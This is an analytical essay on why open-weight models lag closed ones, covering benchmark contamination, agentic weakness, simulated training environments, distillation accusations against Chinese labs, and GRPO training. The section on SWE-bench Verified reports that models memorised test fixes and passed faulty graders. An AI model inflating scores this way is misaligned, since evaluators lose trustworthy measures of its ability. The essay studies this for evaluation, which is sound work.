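*How far behind are open models?* (Ihle, 2026) compared the lag of open-weight models on nine published tests and eight held-back ones in May 2026. Ihle took about 110 measurements of how long open-weight models took to reach each score level after the first closed model did. The lag was four to six months on published tests and eight to ten months on held-back ones. On both sets, it had been shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and had grown since. Epoch AI cites open models' weaker results on held-back tests as one reason its own four-month estimate may be too low.

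Agentic work cannot explain this difference, because both sets consist mostly of static tests. The only clearly agentic tests are Terminal-Bench in the published set and METR's time horizons in the held-back set. The held-back tests also include two sets of hard mathematics problems and two of abstract puzzles. Open-weight models were therefore further behind on held-back questions too, as the exposure explanation predicts.

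Ihle also sorted the tests into four categories by the ability they measure. The lag was clearly longest for reasoning, but all three reasoning tests were held back, so either the subject or the secrecy could be the cause. Ihle concluded that there was too little data to say much about the categories.

Held-back tests also tend to be unusual by design, so a model with narrow training might do badly on one made of abstract puzzles even if its author had published every puzzle.

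Several flaws in the data probably exaggerate the difference between the published and held-back lags. Epoch AI's collection had almost no Humanity's Last Exam scores for Chinese open-weight models, so Ihle added five by hand from public sources, including developers' own reports. Those five are the only open-weight results that count on this published test, and if they are too high, the lag is too short. Among the held-back tests, OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the abstract puzzles, has to send them to closed developers' servers to test their models. The held-back lag is too long if either kind of access raised closed models' scores, or if faulty hosting lowered open-weight models' scores. Only six of the 17 tests have scores that fully passed Ihle's check for independence and comparability: GPQA Diamond and two mathematics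 tests among the published tests, and WeirdML, SimpleBench and METR's time horizons among the held-back ones.

Gaps in testing also make the lags harder to measure. For each measurement, Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether an untested model would probably have reached the level first. Ihle overruled it in several cases, always to accept a measurement it had rejected. Closed models are also tested more heavily, which gives them more chances at a lucky early score, and this may lengthen the measured lags.

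The method also records a lag for every level a new model passes. Suppose closed models reached 30% in July and 50% in November, and an open-weight model jumps from 25% to 52% the following April. The model is five months behind at the highest level it passed, 50%, but the method also records a nine-month lag at 30%. One measurement puts Kimi K2.5 ten months behind for this reason, although Ihle says the model was closer to the frontier. An evaluator who rarely tests open-weight models will see bigger jumps and so record longer lags. This may happen more on held-back tests, which would explain some of the difference, so the size of Ihle's result is less trustworthy than its direction.

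### How exposure raises a score

A test is most directly exposed when its own tasks appear in the training data. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs from 12 open-source Python projects, so both the tasks and the correct fixes are public, and AI developers train on public code. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what three closed models had memorized about the tasks. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the original fix or the exact wording for some tasks. Gemini did so for one task when given only its ID number.

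Remembering the original fixes is especially useful on this test because many of its grading programs are faulty. Engineers working for OpenAI checked 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. One grading program calls a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the task description. A model can fix the bug and still fail because it used another name, but one that remembers the original fix will pass. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. They make up 6.2% of the test, nearly as much as the seven-point gap between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

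OpenAI's audit covered only closed models, so it does not show that open-weight models benefit more. But even without cheating, open-weight models have the advantage of more time. Suppose an evaluator publishes a test in January, a closed model reaches 60% in February, and an open-weight model reaches 60% in August. The test's tasks and solutions had one month to get into the closed model's training data and seven months to get into the open-weight model's. A published test can therefore give a shorter lag than a held-back one even if all developers treat tests the same way.

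OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, where it found less memorisation and no model that could reproduce a complete repair from memory. Cloutier and colleagues consider that test problematic too, and picked newer agentic tests to limit memorisation. They found lags of 4.8 and six months on published agentic tests, close to the four to six months Ihle found on published tests of mostly static questions. So agentic work did not seem to add much to the lag when the tests were public.

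A developer can also prepare for a test without seeing its tasks, by training on similar ones. Lambert thinks Chinese developers can keep up on any test in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index if someone can build a training environment that resembles it. He also presumes they focus slightly more on benchmarks than the leading American developers, because they want to appear close behind. Training on similar tasks can teach a real skill, since a model that repairs thousands of programs should get better at repairing programs. It inflates the score only to the extent that the skill doesn't carry over to other work.

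Lambert calls it naive to attribute the Chinese models' results to overfitting alone, and notes that they do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests. But he finds them less robust in use. They handle long inputs less well, and he has to restart them with a fresh history more often than Claude or OpenAI's Codex, which suggests they are weaker at long agentic work.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a model's lag averages six months over many tests, with a standard deviation of two months. If its developer publishes only the best third of the results, the published lag averages 3.8 months, without any special training. V4 Pro trails by about two months on the tests DeepSeek chose and by about eight months on CAISI's. Publishing only the best third could produce that whole six-month difference if the standard deviation were about 5.5 months, so selection is probably just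 part of the reason.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro's gaps, sorted two ways

The tests CAISI ran on V4 Pro included two held-back ones, CAISI's own PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. The table groups GPT-5.5's leads over V4 Pro, measured in log-odds, by task type and by whether the tasks are public.

| | Published | Held back |
|---|---|---|
| Static | FrontierScience 0.28, GPQA Diamond 0.98 | ARC-AGI-2 1.49 |
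| Agentic | SWE-bench Verified 0.40, CTF-Archive-Diamond 1.65 | PortBench 1.51 |

The gaps on the two held-back tests are almost equal, although one test is static and the other agentic. Among static tests, the gap on the held-back test is 0.86 larger than the average gap on the published ones. This favours exposure as the explanation. The results for Claude Opus 4.6 are similar. It led V4 Pro by 0.69 on ARC-AGI-2 and 0.65 on PortBench, but by only 0.12 on GPQA Diamond, and it was slightly behind on FrontierScience.

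CTF-Archive-Diamond does not fit the pattern of larger gaps on held-back tests. It has the largest gap of all, but its hacking exercises come from a platform run by Arizona State University. However, CAISI selected the exercises, so developers may have had access to them without treating them as a test to prepare for. If CTF-Archive-Diamond is counted as a held-back test, the held-back agentic gap averages 1.58, the published one is 0.40, and exposure explains nearly all the differences in the table.

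If we correct for the faults in SWE-bench Verified, the table no longer favours exposure over agentic weakness. If about 82 of the test's 500 problems cannot be passed honestly, the highest fair score is 83.6%. GPT-5.5 scored 81% and V4 Pro scored 74%. If neither passed any faulty problem, they solved 97% and 89% of the sound ones, and the gap between them grows from 0.40 to 1.40. All the agentic gaps would then be between 1.4 and 1.65, whether or not the tests were published, and only the published static tests would have small gaps. This correction assumes that neither model had memorised the fixes, which may be wrong, but it shows that the comparison depends heavily on one flawed test.

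Each held-back cell contains only one test, so the table also cannot show whether a gap comes from the test being held back or from its subject. ARC-AGI-2 might have a large gap because V4 Pro is bad at abstract puzzles, whether or not it has seen them. The table also compares scores, not lags in months.

GPT-5.4 mini, a closed model, roughly matched V4 Pro on public tests. If preparation had raised V4 Pro's public scores more than GPT-5.4 mini's, V4 Pro should have fallen behind on PortBench, which neither developer could see. Instead, it scored three points higher. Sampling error could hide a small disadvantage, and OpenAI may have prepared its small model just as thoroughly, but this comparison gives no sign that exposure helped the open-weight model more.

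### Tests that few developers train for

Developers have little reason to prepare for an unfamiliar test, even if some of its tasks are public. One example is Ihle's *WeirdML*, in which a model writes programs that learn from small, strange datasets. In one task, the program must learn from 1,000 examples to tell circles from stars, given 512 points of which some trace the shape and the rest are noise. The model can submit code up to five times, and only its best attempt counts. After each of the first four attempts, it sees its accuracy and any error messages. Ihle has published details of six tasks and keeps the rest hidden. WeirdML falls between a static and an agentic test because it gives the model a few rounds of feedback.

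Open-weight models have done badly on WeirdML. Ihle's earlier article, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* (2025), found that they had not caught up with OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months. On METR's tasks, which are also held back and much more agentic, DeepSeek-R1 passed o1-preview after 4.3 months. Neither secrecy nor agentic work explains the much longer lag on WeirdML.

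*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) is a much longer test. An agent receives a sum of money at the start of the 2023–24 English Premier League season and bets on football matches until the season ends. It has to build its own forecasting model from match results since 1993, past odds and detailed player statistics. After every match day it receives the new results and can revise its approach. One season takes 500 to 1,000 tool calls.

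The name refers to the Kelly formula for sizing bets. If a bet wins with probability p and pays r pounds per pound staked, the best share of one's money to stake is (rp − (1 − p)) / r. At even odds and a 55% chance of winning, the best stake is 10%. Grady and colleagues ran each model five times and scored its strategy against 45 criteria written with betting experts. The table also lists each model's ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in May 2026.

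| Model | Weights | ECI | Average return | Strategy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 156.1 | −7.9% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 155.3 | −11.2% | 26.5% |
| GLM-5 | Open | 146.6 | −51.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Closed | 156.6 | −66.0% | 8.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | 148.2 | −89.6% | 12.7% |

The two best models are closed, and the open-weight models lost at least half of their money on average. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, also closed, had the highest general ability of the five and still did worse than GLM-5 on both measures. The returns are very noisy. The difference between GPT-5.4 and GLM-5 narrowly misses the usual standard of significance, and the difference between GLM-5 and Gemini is well short of it. Grady and colleagues warn that their calculations may overstate significance because every run used the same season. The results also can't be used to estimate a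 lag in months, because all five models came out within six weeks of each other.

Records of individual runs show the agentic weakness in more detail. In one run, Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly formula but never used it, because it kept formatting its tool calls wrongly. It eventually staked 98% of its remaining money on one match by accident. In another run, it sent the same broken command about 50 times. GLM-5 wrote three accurate criticisms of its own forecasts in one run and acted on none of them. Both models had knowledge that a static test would reward but failed to apply it over a long task. The closed models had the same problem in milder form. In one run, GPT-5.4 discussed the Kelly formula at length and then used a simpler rule.

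KellyBench is unfamiliar, but anyone can use it through an open interface that includes three earlier seasons for training. The results of the 2023–24 season were also public before developers trained these models. In one run, GPT-5.4 recalled that Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City, but still followed its forecasting model as the instructions required.

Open-weight models come much closer to the frontier on other unfamiliar or held-back tests. Composite (2026) built a new test of long web-browser tasks from records of real professional work. GLM-5.2 finished 11 points behind two Claude models tied for first, and ahead of every model tested from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Gradient looked for evaluators that use private tasks and run every model in the same software. One was Vals AI, whose index covers finance, law, tax, healthcare and coding. Kimi K3 ranked third on that index, behind Claude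 Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Fable 5 was only 37 days old when Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, so the lag was little more than a month if Vals AI had tested the earlier closed models.

The gap between two models can also depend on a test's subject, even when the evaluator stays the same. On the legal tasks in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 22.0% and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 22.5%. On the company's finance tasks, Fable 5.1's score was more than double Kimi's. Both sets require long agentic work, and exposure does not explain the difference either, unless developers had much better access to the legal tasks.

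### An experiment that would settle the matter

A better test of the two explanations would use equivalent tasks and vary only whether they are published and how models work on them. Evaluators could write a large set of problems and publish a randomly chosen half, so that the two halves are equally hard on average. Liu, An and colleagues do something similar with a static reasoning test in *General365*, releasing half of the questions and holding back the rest to detect contamination.

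Each problem would also need a static and an agentic version. *Agentic WeirdML* shows how this can work. Ihle gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 the usual WeirdML tasks, but let them explore the data and test their code before submitting it. GPT-5.5 rose from 84.9% to 88.3%, and Opus 4.7 from 76.4% to 87.9%. The gap between them shrank from 8.5 points to 0.4, although each used its own developer's scaffold and both were close to the apparent maximum of about 92%. Ihle didn't test any open-weight models this way. Doing so would show whether they fall further behind when the problem stays the same and only the way of working changes.

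The evaluators would test closed and open-weight models released before and after half of the test was published. The older models should do equally well on both halves. If exposure causes the longer lag, newer open-weight models should score higher on the published half than on the held-back half, by a wider margin than newer closed models do, in both the static and agentic versions. If agentic weakness causes it, the newer open-weight models should have a longer lag on the agentic versions in both halves. If both are causes, comparing the two versions across the two halves would show how much each contributes.

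Evaluators can detect remembered answers by randomly splitting a test into published and held-back halves, but they can't detect training on similar tasks this way, because it raises the scores on both halves. To detect such training, they would need a further set of tasks whose whole format is secret. They would also have to replace held-back tasks after use, because testing a closed model usually means sending the tasks to its developer.

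The number of tasks would be the main practical limit. With scores near 50%, each half would need about 400 tasks for a true ten-point difference between the halves to be statistically significant four times out of five. Opus 4.7 cost $9 per task on Agentic WeirdML, and at that price one attempt at all 800 tasks would cost about $7,200 per model. Grady and colleagues put a single KellyBench season at about $2,000 for a model like GPT-5.4, so 800 jobs of that length would cost about $1.6 million. Evaluators can afford this experiment for tasks of moderate length, but for the longest jobs, where the disagreement is greatest, they would have to use far fewer tasks and accept much less certain results.

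## Training data for agents

If open-weight models are weaker at long tasks, one possible reason is that their developers have too few examples of such tasks to train on. To train a model to answer science questions, developers can start with old exams and with textbooks and papers that explain the subject, but people rarely write down how they did a week of work.

When a programmer ports a program from Python to Rust, the finished version may be on GitHub, along with a short note about each change. The compiler errors, the wrong guess about empty cells and the hour lost to broken sorting are not there, because the programmer had no reason to keep them. Even so, programming is better documented than most office work. Lambert points out that GitHub holds huge amounts of code, while the data for newer agentic tasks in accounting, law and healthcare is more private.

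To practise a job, a model needs more than a full record of it. It needs a machine with files to open, programs that respond to commands, and a check on the result that it can't easily cheat, whereas a question needs only a text and an answer key. Pretraining is also poorly suited to long records. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, its main model of 2025, on 15.5 trillion tokens, mostly in pieces of 4,096 tokens (roughly 3,000 words). It used only about 60 billion tokens in pieces of 32,000, and a complete record of the port could easily be longer than one of those pieces.

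Developers who want more agent data can simulate it, buy it, collect it from their own users or copy it from a stronger model.

### Simulated work

For Kimi K2, Moonshot AI simulated most kinds of tool use. Its engineers first took descriptions of more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub, all written for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to software. They then generated over 20,000 invented tools, starting from broad fields such as financial trading and robot control and working down to particular uses. The invented tools don't have to work, because another program simulates them.

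Next, they created thousands of agents by pairing different instructions with different sets of tools, and generated tasks for each agent. Each task had a marking scheme that set out what counted as success, how the agent was expected to use its tools and what to check along the way. For example, an agent with a booking tool and a calendar might have to move a passenger to a later flight that doesn't clash with a meeting.

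A language model then played the passenger, with a made-up personality and way of talking, while a simulator stood in for the tools. The simulator kept track of events, so a seat the agent had booked stayed booked, and it made some calls fail or only partly succeed. A judge model then compared each attempt with the marking scheme, and Moonshot AI kept only the successful ones. The method can produce tens of thousands of examples. For programming, the company also used real machines that ran the code and its tests.

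A simulator can be wrong without anyone noticing. If it lets the agent book a seat on a full flight, the judge may well approve the booking, and the model learns a behavior that fails with a real airline.

Keeping only successful attempts also makes long examples expensive. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and any mistake ruins the attempt. It completes 60% of ten-step tasks, so 10,000 good examples take about 16,700 attempts. It completes only 0.6% of 100-step tasks, so the same number of examples takes about 1.7 million attempts. Each attempt is also ten times as long, so the developer pays for about 1,000 times as many steps. A model that gets 98% of steps right would need only about 75,000 attempts at the 100-step tasks. A developer who is already ahead can therefore make the next batch of training data for far less than one who is behind, and this advantage grows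 with the length of the task.

Other open-weight developers use similar methods. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on another family of open models, describes real agentic data as scarce. Its pipeline builds a working environment from only the name of a field, such as flight booking. To get closer to paid work, the developers also drew tasks from O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They simulated the tools because live ones limit the number of requests and are unstable at scale. The model that simulates the tools first checks that the agent has supplied every required input, invented none and used the right data types. These checks should teach an agent to format its calls properly, which Kimi K2.5 failed to do in one of its disastrous betting seasons. They can't show whether the real tool would have returned the same answer as the simulation.

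Simulated examples also tend to be short. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes a set of 161,608 examples totaling about 1.3 billion tokens, or about 8,000 tokens each. After training on simulated data alone, before any dedicated reinforcement learning, the model scored 60 on Tau²-Bench, a test of customer-service conversations. That is a respectable score, but the tasks are fairly short, so it is weak evidence of how the model would perform on 20-hour tasks.

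Such data is cheap, though. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, so 1.3 billion tokens would cost about $20,000. The same amount would pay a security expert $100 an hour for ten attempts at The Last Ones, the simulated network attack.

Public text lacks work records but may still be useful for training agents. *Unlocking Implicit Experience* (2026) turns ordinary writing into multi-step examples of tool use, without starting from a fixed list of tools, and reports large gains for models trained on them. Instructions for filing a tax return, for instance, contain most of the steps an agent would need, but they usually leave out what to do when a client's receipts are missing.

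Kimi K3 practised on a much larger scale. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes, or small isolated computers, while training and testing the model. Simulated examples can teach a model roughly how to use a tool, but a sandbox returns the actual results of the model's own commands. The company could save a sandbox's state in 133 milliseconds and restore it in 49. Saved states let a developer pause a long attempt or restart it from the middle, so the model can practise the 51st step without repeating the first 50. The company also trained nine specialised teacher models, covering general, agentic and coding work at three levels of reasoning effort, and merged their skills into one model.

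### Environments for sale

Developers can also buy environments from specialist companies. Building one means choosing realistic tasks, assembling the files, reproducing the software and writing a grader that accepts every good solution and no bad ones. Prices are mostly private, but Lambert writes that a few leading American developers pay "astronomical sums" for new environments and datasets, and that close followers, often Chinese, buy them later at a steep discount. He compares the economics to building chip factories, where the first customers bear most of the cost.

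This arrangement helps followers catch up cheaply, but it also delays them. Suppose a leading developer buys a set of accounting tasks in January and releases a model trained on them in April. The seller offers the set to others in June, and an open-weight developer who works just as fast releases its model in September. The open-weight model then trails in accounting by five months, which is how long the seller waited. Developers face no such delay when they train on published textbooks. A longer lag on agentic tasks than on static tests could therefore come from the terms of sale, even if the two developers were equally skilled.

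The delay should be longest in new fields, where few environments are on the market, and shortest in coding, where developers can build their own from public software. Lambert therefore expects open models to struggle most with specialised office work. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weak results on Surge AI's finance tasks fit this prediction, but its strong results on the legal tasks don't, since legal files are no easier to get than financial ones. Surge AI also sells training data, so a model could have an advantage on its tests if the model's developer had bought similar data from the company.

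A follower that buys an environment at a discount also gets it late. By then, the leading models may have learned most of what they can from it, and newer tests will focus on tasks it doesn't cover.

### Records of real use

A company whose coding agent has many users can learn from their sessions. When a programmer asks for a fix, the product can record the request, the files the agent opened, the commands it ran and their output. It may also record what the programmer did next. If they accept the change and move on, the fix was probably good. If they undo it, or type "no, the other config file", the company has a specific mistake and its correction. Customers' requests are also more awkward and more vaguely worded than most invented tasks.

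These records are hard to train on directly. Contracts with business customers often forbid training on their data. Each record also shows only one route through a customer's system, so the developer can't let a new model try a different route without rebuilding that system. Even without training on the records, a company can count which kinds of job go wrong and then build or buy environments for them. Moonshot AI did something similar for testing when it based its internal tests of office work for Kimi K3 on problems that kept coming up when people used its agents.

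Open-weight developers are at a disadvantage in collecting training data for agents because others can run their models independently. When a bank runs Kimi K3 on its own servers, Moonshot AI sees none of the sessions. It learns only from people who use its own apps and programming interface, and a shortage of computing power limits how many it can serve. Two days after Kimi K3 launched, demand was close to the limit of Moonshot's servers, and the company stopped accepting new consumer subscriptions.

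Lambert writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are far ahead of both Google and open-weight developers in business adoption. If usage records matter a lot for training agents, Google's models should also do worse as agents than their knowledge test scores suggest. For a while they did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, scored near zero on Surge AI's finance tasks. But poor agent performance could also be the cause of low adoption, since few people use an agent that works badly. Gemini 4 Argon has since done far better on those tasks, so a developer with fewer business users can evidently catch up.

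### Copying a stronger model

Distillation is a standard method of training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, and Moonshot AI used it to merge Kimi K3's nine teacher models. It is controversial when a company uses it to copy a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

Copying answers works well for static questions. A student model trained on thousands of good replies to questions like the muon one sees the problem, the method and the result together. On a test it faces the same kind of situation, a new question with no earlier context.

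A student model learns less from a copied sequence of actions, partly because closed developers usually hide their models' full reasoning. Suppose the agent porting the Python program opens a settings file at step 40. It may be following up on an odd warning from step 12 or checking a guess about empty cells, but the record includes only the action. A student trained on that record may learn to open settings files at around step 40 without learning why.

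Competitors have tried to recover the missing reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out step by step. An explanation written afterwards may be sensible but differ from the reasoning that produced the answer. This hardly matters for a physics problem, because any valid derivation will do. It matters more on a long job, where the useful part is often why the agent dropped one approach and tried another.

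The student's own mistakes are a bigger problem. Records of a strong agent mostly show situations that a strong agent gets into, so the student's first mistake puts it in an unfamiliar situation. Suppose the student has an error rate of ε per step, say 1%, while the situation resembles its training data, and in the worst case gets every step wrong after its first mistake. The chance that it has gone wrong by step t is 1 − (1 − ε)ᵗ, or roughly εt while that is small. Over T steps, this adds up to about εT²/2 wrong steps, compared with εT for a student that recovers at once.

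With the exact formula, the student that never recovers averages 0.5 wrong steps on a ten-step job and 37 on a 100-step job, compared with 0.1 and 1 for a student that always recovers. Real models fall between the two, but for any model that recovers poorly, copying becomes less effective as jobs get longer.

Cleaning the training data can make it harder for a student model to learn to recover from errors. *EnvFactory* (2026), which presents a system for building practice environments automatically, reports filtering failed tool calls out of the sequences the student copies, so that it doesn't learn to make bad calls. If the failures are also removed from the history before later steps, the student never sees how to recover from one. Hand-made examples don't always help either. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) reports that adding human-designed demonstrations for visual tasks made the model generalise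 worse.

A developer can avoid much of the problem by having the student model attempt tasks and the stronger model grade its attempts, so that the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek's prompts also included such grading tasks, in which Claude scored answers for use in reinforcement learning.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It later made a similar accusation against Alibaba, covering 22 April to 5 June, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the American think tank SCSP. The last column of the table converts the exchange counts into complete jobs, assuming each exchange is one step of a 100-step job.

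| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What Anthropic believes it was after | Equivalent 100-step jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically safe answers | 1,500 |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning, tool use, coding, computer use, vision | 34,000 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 130,000 |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Agentic reasoning, software engineering, long tasks | 288,000 |

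DeepSeek's total is too small to teach a model much about long jobs, though it could yield a useful set of reasoning examples. Moonshot AI's and MiniMax's totals are comparable to the simulated sets described above, which range from tens of thousands of examples for Kimi K2 to about 160,000 in the Solar Open report. Alibaba's total is larger. Not every exchange was a step in a job, so the last column is an upper limit for the known traffic.

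Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details of the requests and information from other firms. In Moonshot AI's case, the request details matched the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. SCSP notes that nobody has independently verified the counts. Anthropic competes with all four companies, and it uses the accusations to argue for tighter controls on chip exports to China.

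The US government joined in that July, when Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot AI of distilling Claude Fable 5 on a large scale for Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). China rejected the claim and said its AI industry had progressed independently (The News International, 2026, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*). Some researchers also saw no evidence for the accusation (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

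Moonshot AI denied rumours of distillation on 21 July, before the news of Kratsios's accusation. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its enterprise business, attributed Kimi K3's improvement to a new architecture and a more efficient training method. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, attacked Moonshot AI for releasing such a strong open-weight model but accepted that distillation could not account for the model's performance. The new architecture and training method don't fully explain why a model improves faster at one kind of task than another, because more efficient training should improve it at everything.

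Another Moonshot AI employee, Randy Xia, replied to Kratsios that Fable had come out on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. He joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would deserve a Guinness world record (quoted in 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). Anthropic had actually launched Fable 5 on 9 June, 37 days before Moonshot AI announced its model. That is still too short to pretrain a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch, but probably long enough to add copied outputs to the last stages of post-training, so Xia's reply rules out only the most extreme version of the accusation.

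In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens and called distillation "the critical core" of how they develop models. The agencies said that Moonshot AI used a significant amount of Fable 5 data for Kimi K3, without giving a figure, and that Z.ai had collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by mid-2026. On 30 September, OpenAI publicly accused Moonshot AI of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

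Some dates in the agencies' account of DeepSeek are inconsistent. The agencies list 12 models that they say DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed. Later versions of R1 and V3 could have used some of them, but the list also includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out at the end of September 2025, after the period the agencies give. DeepSeek may still have copied models, but mistakes like this are a reason not to rely on the advisory for what went into any particular model.

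### How much copying explains

Lambert thinks that people who treat distillation as the main reason for Chinese progress overlook environments, while the agencies consider distillation central. The two positions overlap because a developer usually needs an environment to copy how an agent works. Claude can issue a command to open a file or run a test, but the customer's software has to carry it out and return the result. To record Claude porting a program to Rust, Moonshot AI would have to supply the program, the compiler and the instructions.

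Proxy services that pass requests to American models could be a source of training data for agents. Chinese companies allegedly reached those models through such services, called "transfer stations", which hide where a request comes from. Anthropic found that one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation with requests from unrelated customers. An operator that stored those customers' sessions would have records of real work, including files and corrections. SCSP warns that using a transfer station doesn't prove a customer is distilling anything.

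Developers can also use copied outputs to build environments. Anthropic says distillers sometimes want tens of thousands of new tasks for reinforcement learning, rather than answers to train on. A developer that gets tasks and grading from Claude and then uses them to train its own model with reinforcement learning combines distillation with environments, and benchmark scores cannot show how much each contributed.

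Kimi K3 appears to have needed far more than copying. The exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Moonshot AI in February correspond to at most 34,000 jobs of 100 steps each. If each of Kimi K3's 51.2 million sandboxes held one attempt, the model's own practice and testing involved about 1,500 times as many attempts. The comparison excludes anything Moonshot AI collected from Fable 5, and one copied success can be as useful for training as many failed attempts. A model that never completes a certain kind of job has no successes of its own to learn from, so a few thousand copied ones may help it begin to succeed.

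Kimi K3 also beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests in Moonshot AI's own comparison. A model trained only to imitate Fable 5 would be unlikely to do that, although one that learned from several models and was then trained further might.

If copying were central, open-weight models should fall further behind when closed developers make copying harder. The agencies recommend that American companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, which would spoil the copied data without alerting them. On the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, Moonshot AI's lag at the release of its weights fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 in July to 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the accusations and any new defences had no visible effect in the first few months. This is only weak evidence against the agencies' view, because outsiders don't know how much access Moonshot AI lost.

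On present evidence, copying probably speeds up early post-training and helps most with short answers, while practice in good environments seems to matter more for long tasks. Open-weight models would therefore lag longer on agentic tasks even if their developers copied as much as they could. Anthropic's figures suggest that agentic skills are what those developers wanted most.

### Kimi K3's weakness at hacking

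The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that copying Claude could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general tests but produced no full exploits for the British and American evaluators. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 largely on Claude's outputs, the model would have seen plenty of ordinary programming but very little exploit writing.

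The evaluators' results don't confirm this hypothesis. The evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so the results show that closed models have a skill customers can't easily copy, but not that Kimi K3 would have acquired that skill if it had been available. Open-weight models also trailed on hacking exercises in 2025, well before Fable 5 existed, although older filters might have had a similar effect.

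GLM-5.3 became good at building exploits after Z.ai trained it on security tasks, which further complicates the idea. Kimi K3 may have had less of this training.

The safeguards also catch tasks other than hacking, which makes the hypothesis easier to test. In Moonshot AI's own evaluation, Fable 5 fell back to a weaker model on 35% of the tasks in SWE Marathon, a set of long software jobs. Someone copying Fable on such jobs would have received weaker work about a third of the time. If filtered outputs explain Kimi K3's weaknesses, it should do unusually badly on whatever the safeguards catch, including tasks unrelated to attacks.

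AISI could test the filtering hypothesis with its 70 short hacking tasks. It would run Fable 5 with the safeguards on, note which tasks they block, and compare Kimi K3's results on those tasks with its results on equally hard tasks that Fable 5 answers. If the hypothesis is right, most of the gap between the two models should be on the blocked tasks. If Kimi K3 is just as far behind on the others, the filters are probably not the reason.

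A training experiment would give a clearer answer, though only a closed developer could run it safely. Anthropic could train two copies of an open-weight model on the same number of Claude's outputs. One copy's data would include successful exploits, and the other's would have ordinary programming in their place. If only the first copy learned to write exploits, the filtering hypothesis would be much more plausible. If neither did, then copying outputs was not enough even without a filter, and lack of practice would better explain Kimi K3's results.

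## Reinforcement learning on long tasks

A developer can use an environment to improve a model only by running the model in it many times and training on the results. This takes far more compute for a long task than for an exam question, so two developers with the same environments but different amounts of compute could end up with very different agents.

### One training step

A training task might be to port a table-sorting program from Python to Rust. The training system gives the task to, say, 16 copies of the model, each on its own machine. The copies generate text partly at random, so they make 16 different attempts, or rollouts. A grader runs hidden tests on each rollout and gives it a 1 if the port works and a 0 if it doesn't. The system then adjusts the model's weights to make the choices in the successful rollouts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, and moves on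 to other tasks.

DeepSeek and Z.ai both use versions of a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each rollout with the rest of its group. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the company's report on its main model of December 2025, defines the advantage of rollout number i as

Âᵢ = Rᵢ − mean(R₁, …, R_G),

where Rᵢ is its grade and G is the number of rollouts in the group. If four of the 16 ports work, the mean is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Some versions also divide by the standard deviation of the grades, as Z.ai does when it trains models on reasoning problems, according to *GLM-5* (2026). The advantages in this example would then be 1.73 and −0.58.

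The training program changes the weights to increase the average, over all rollouts, of

(1/|o|) Σₜ [ min( rₜÂ, clip(rₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Â ) − βD ], with rₜ = π_θ(oₜ) / π_old(oₜ).

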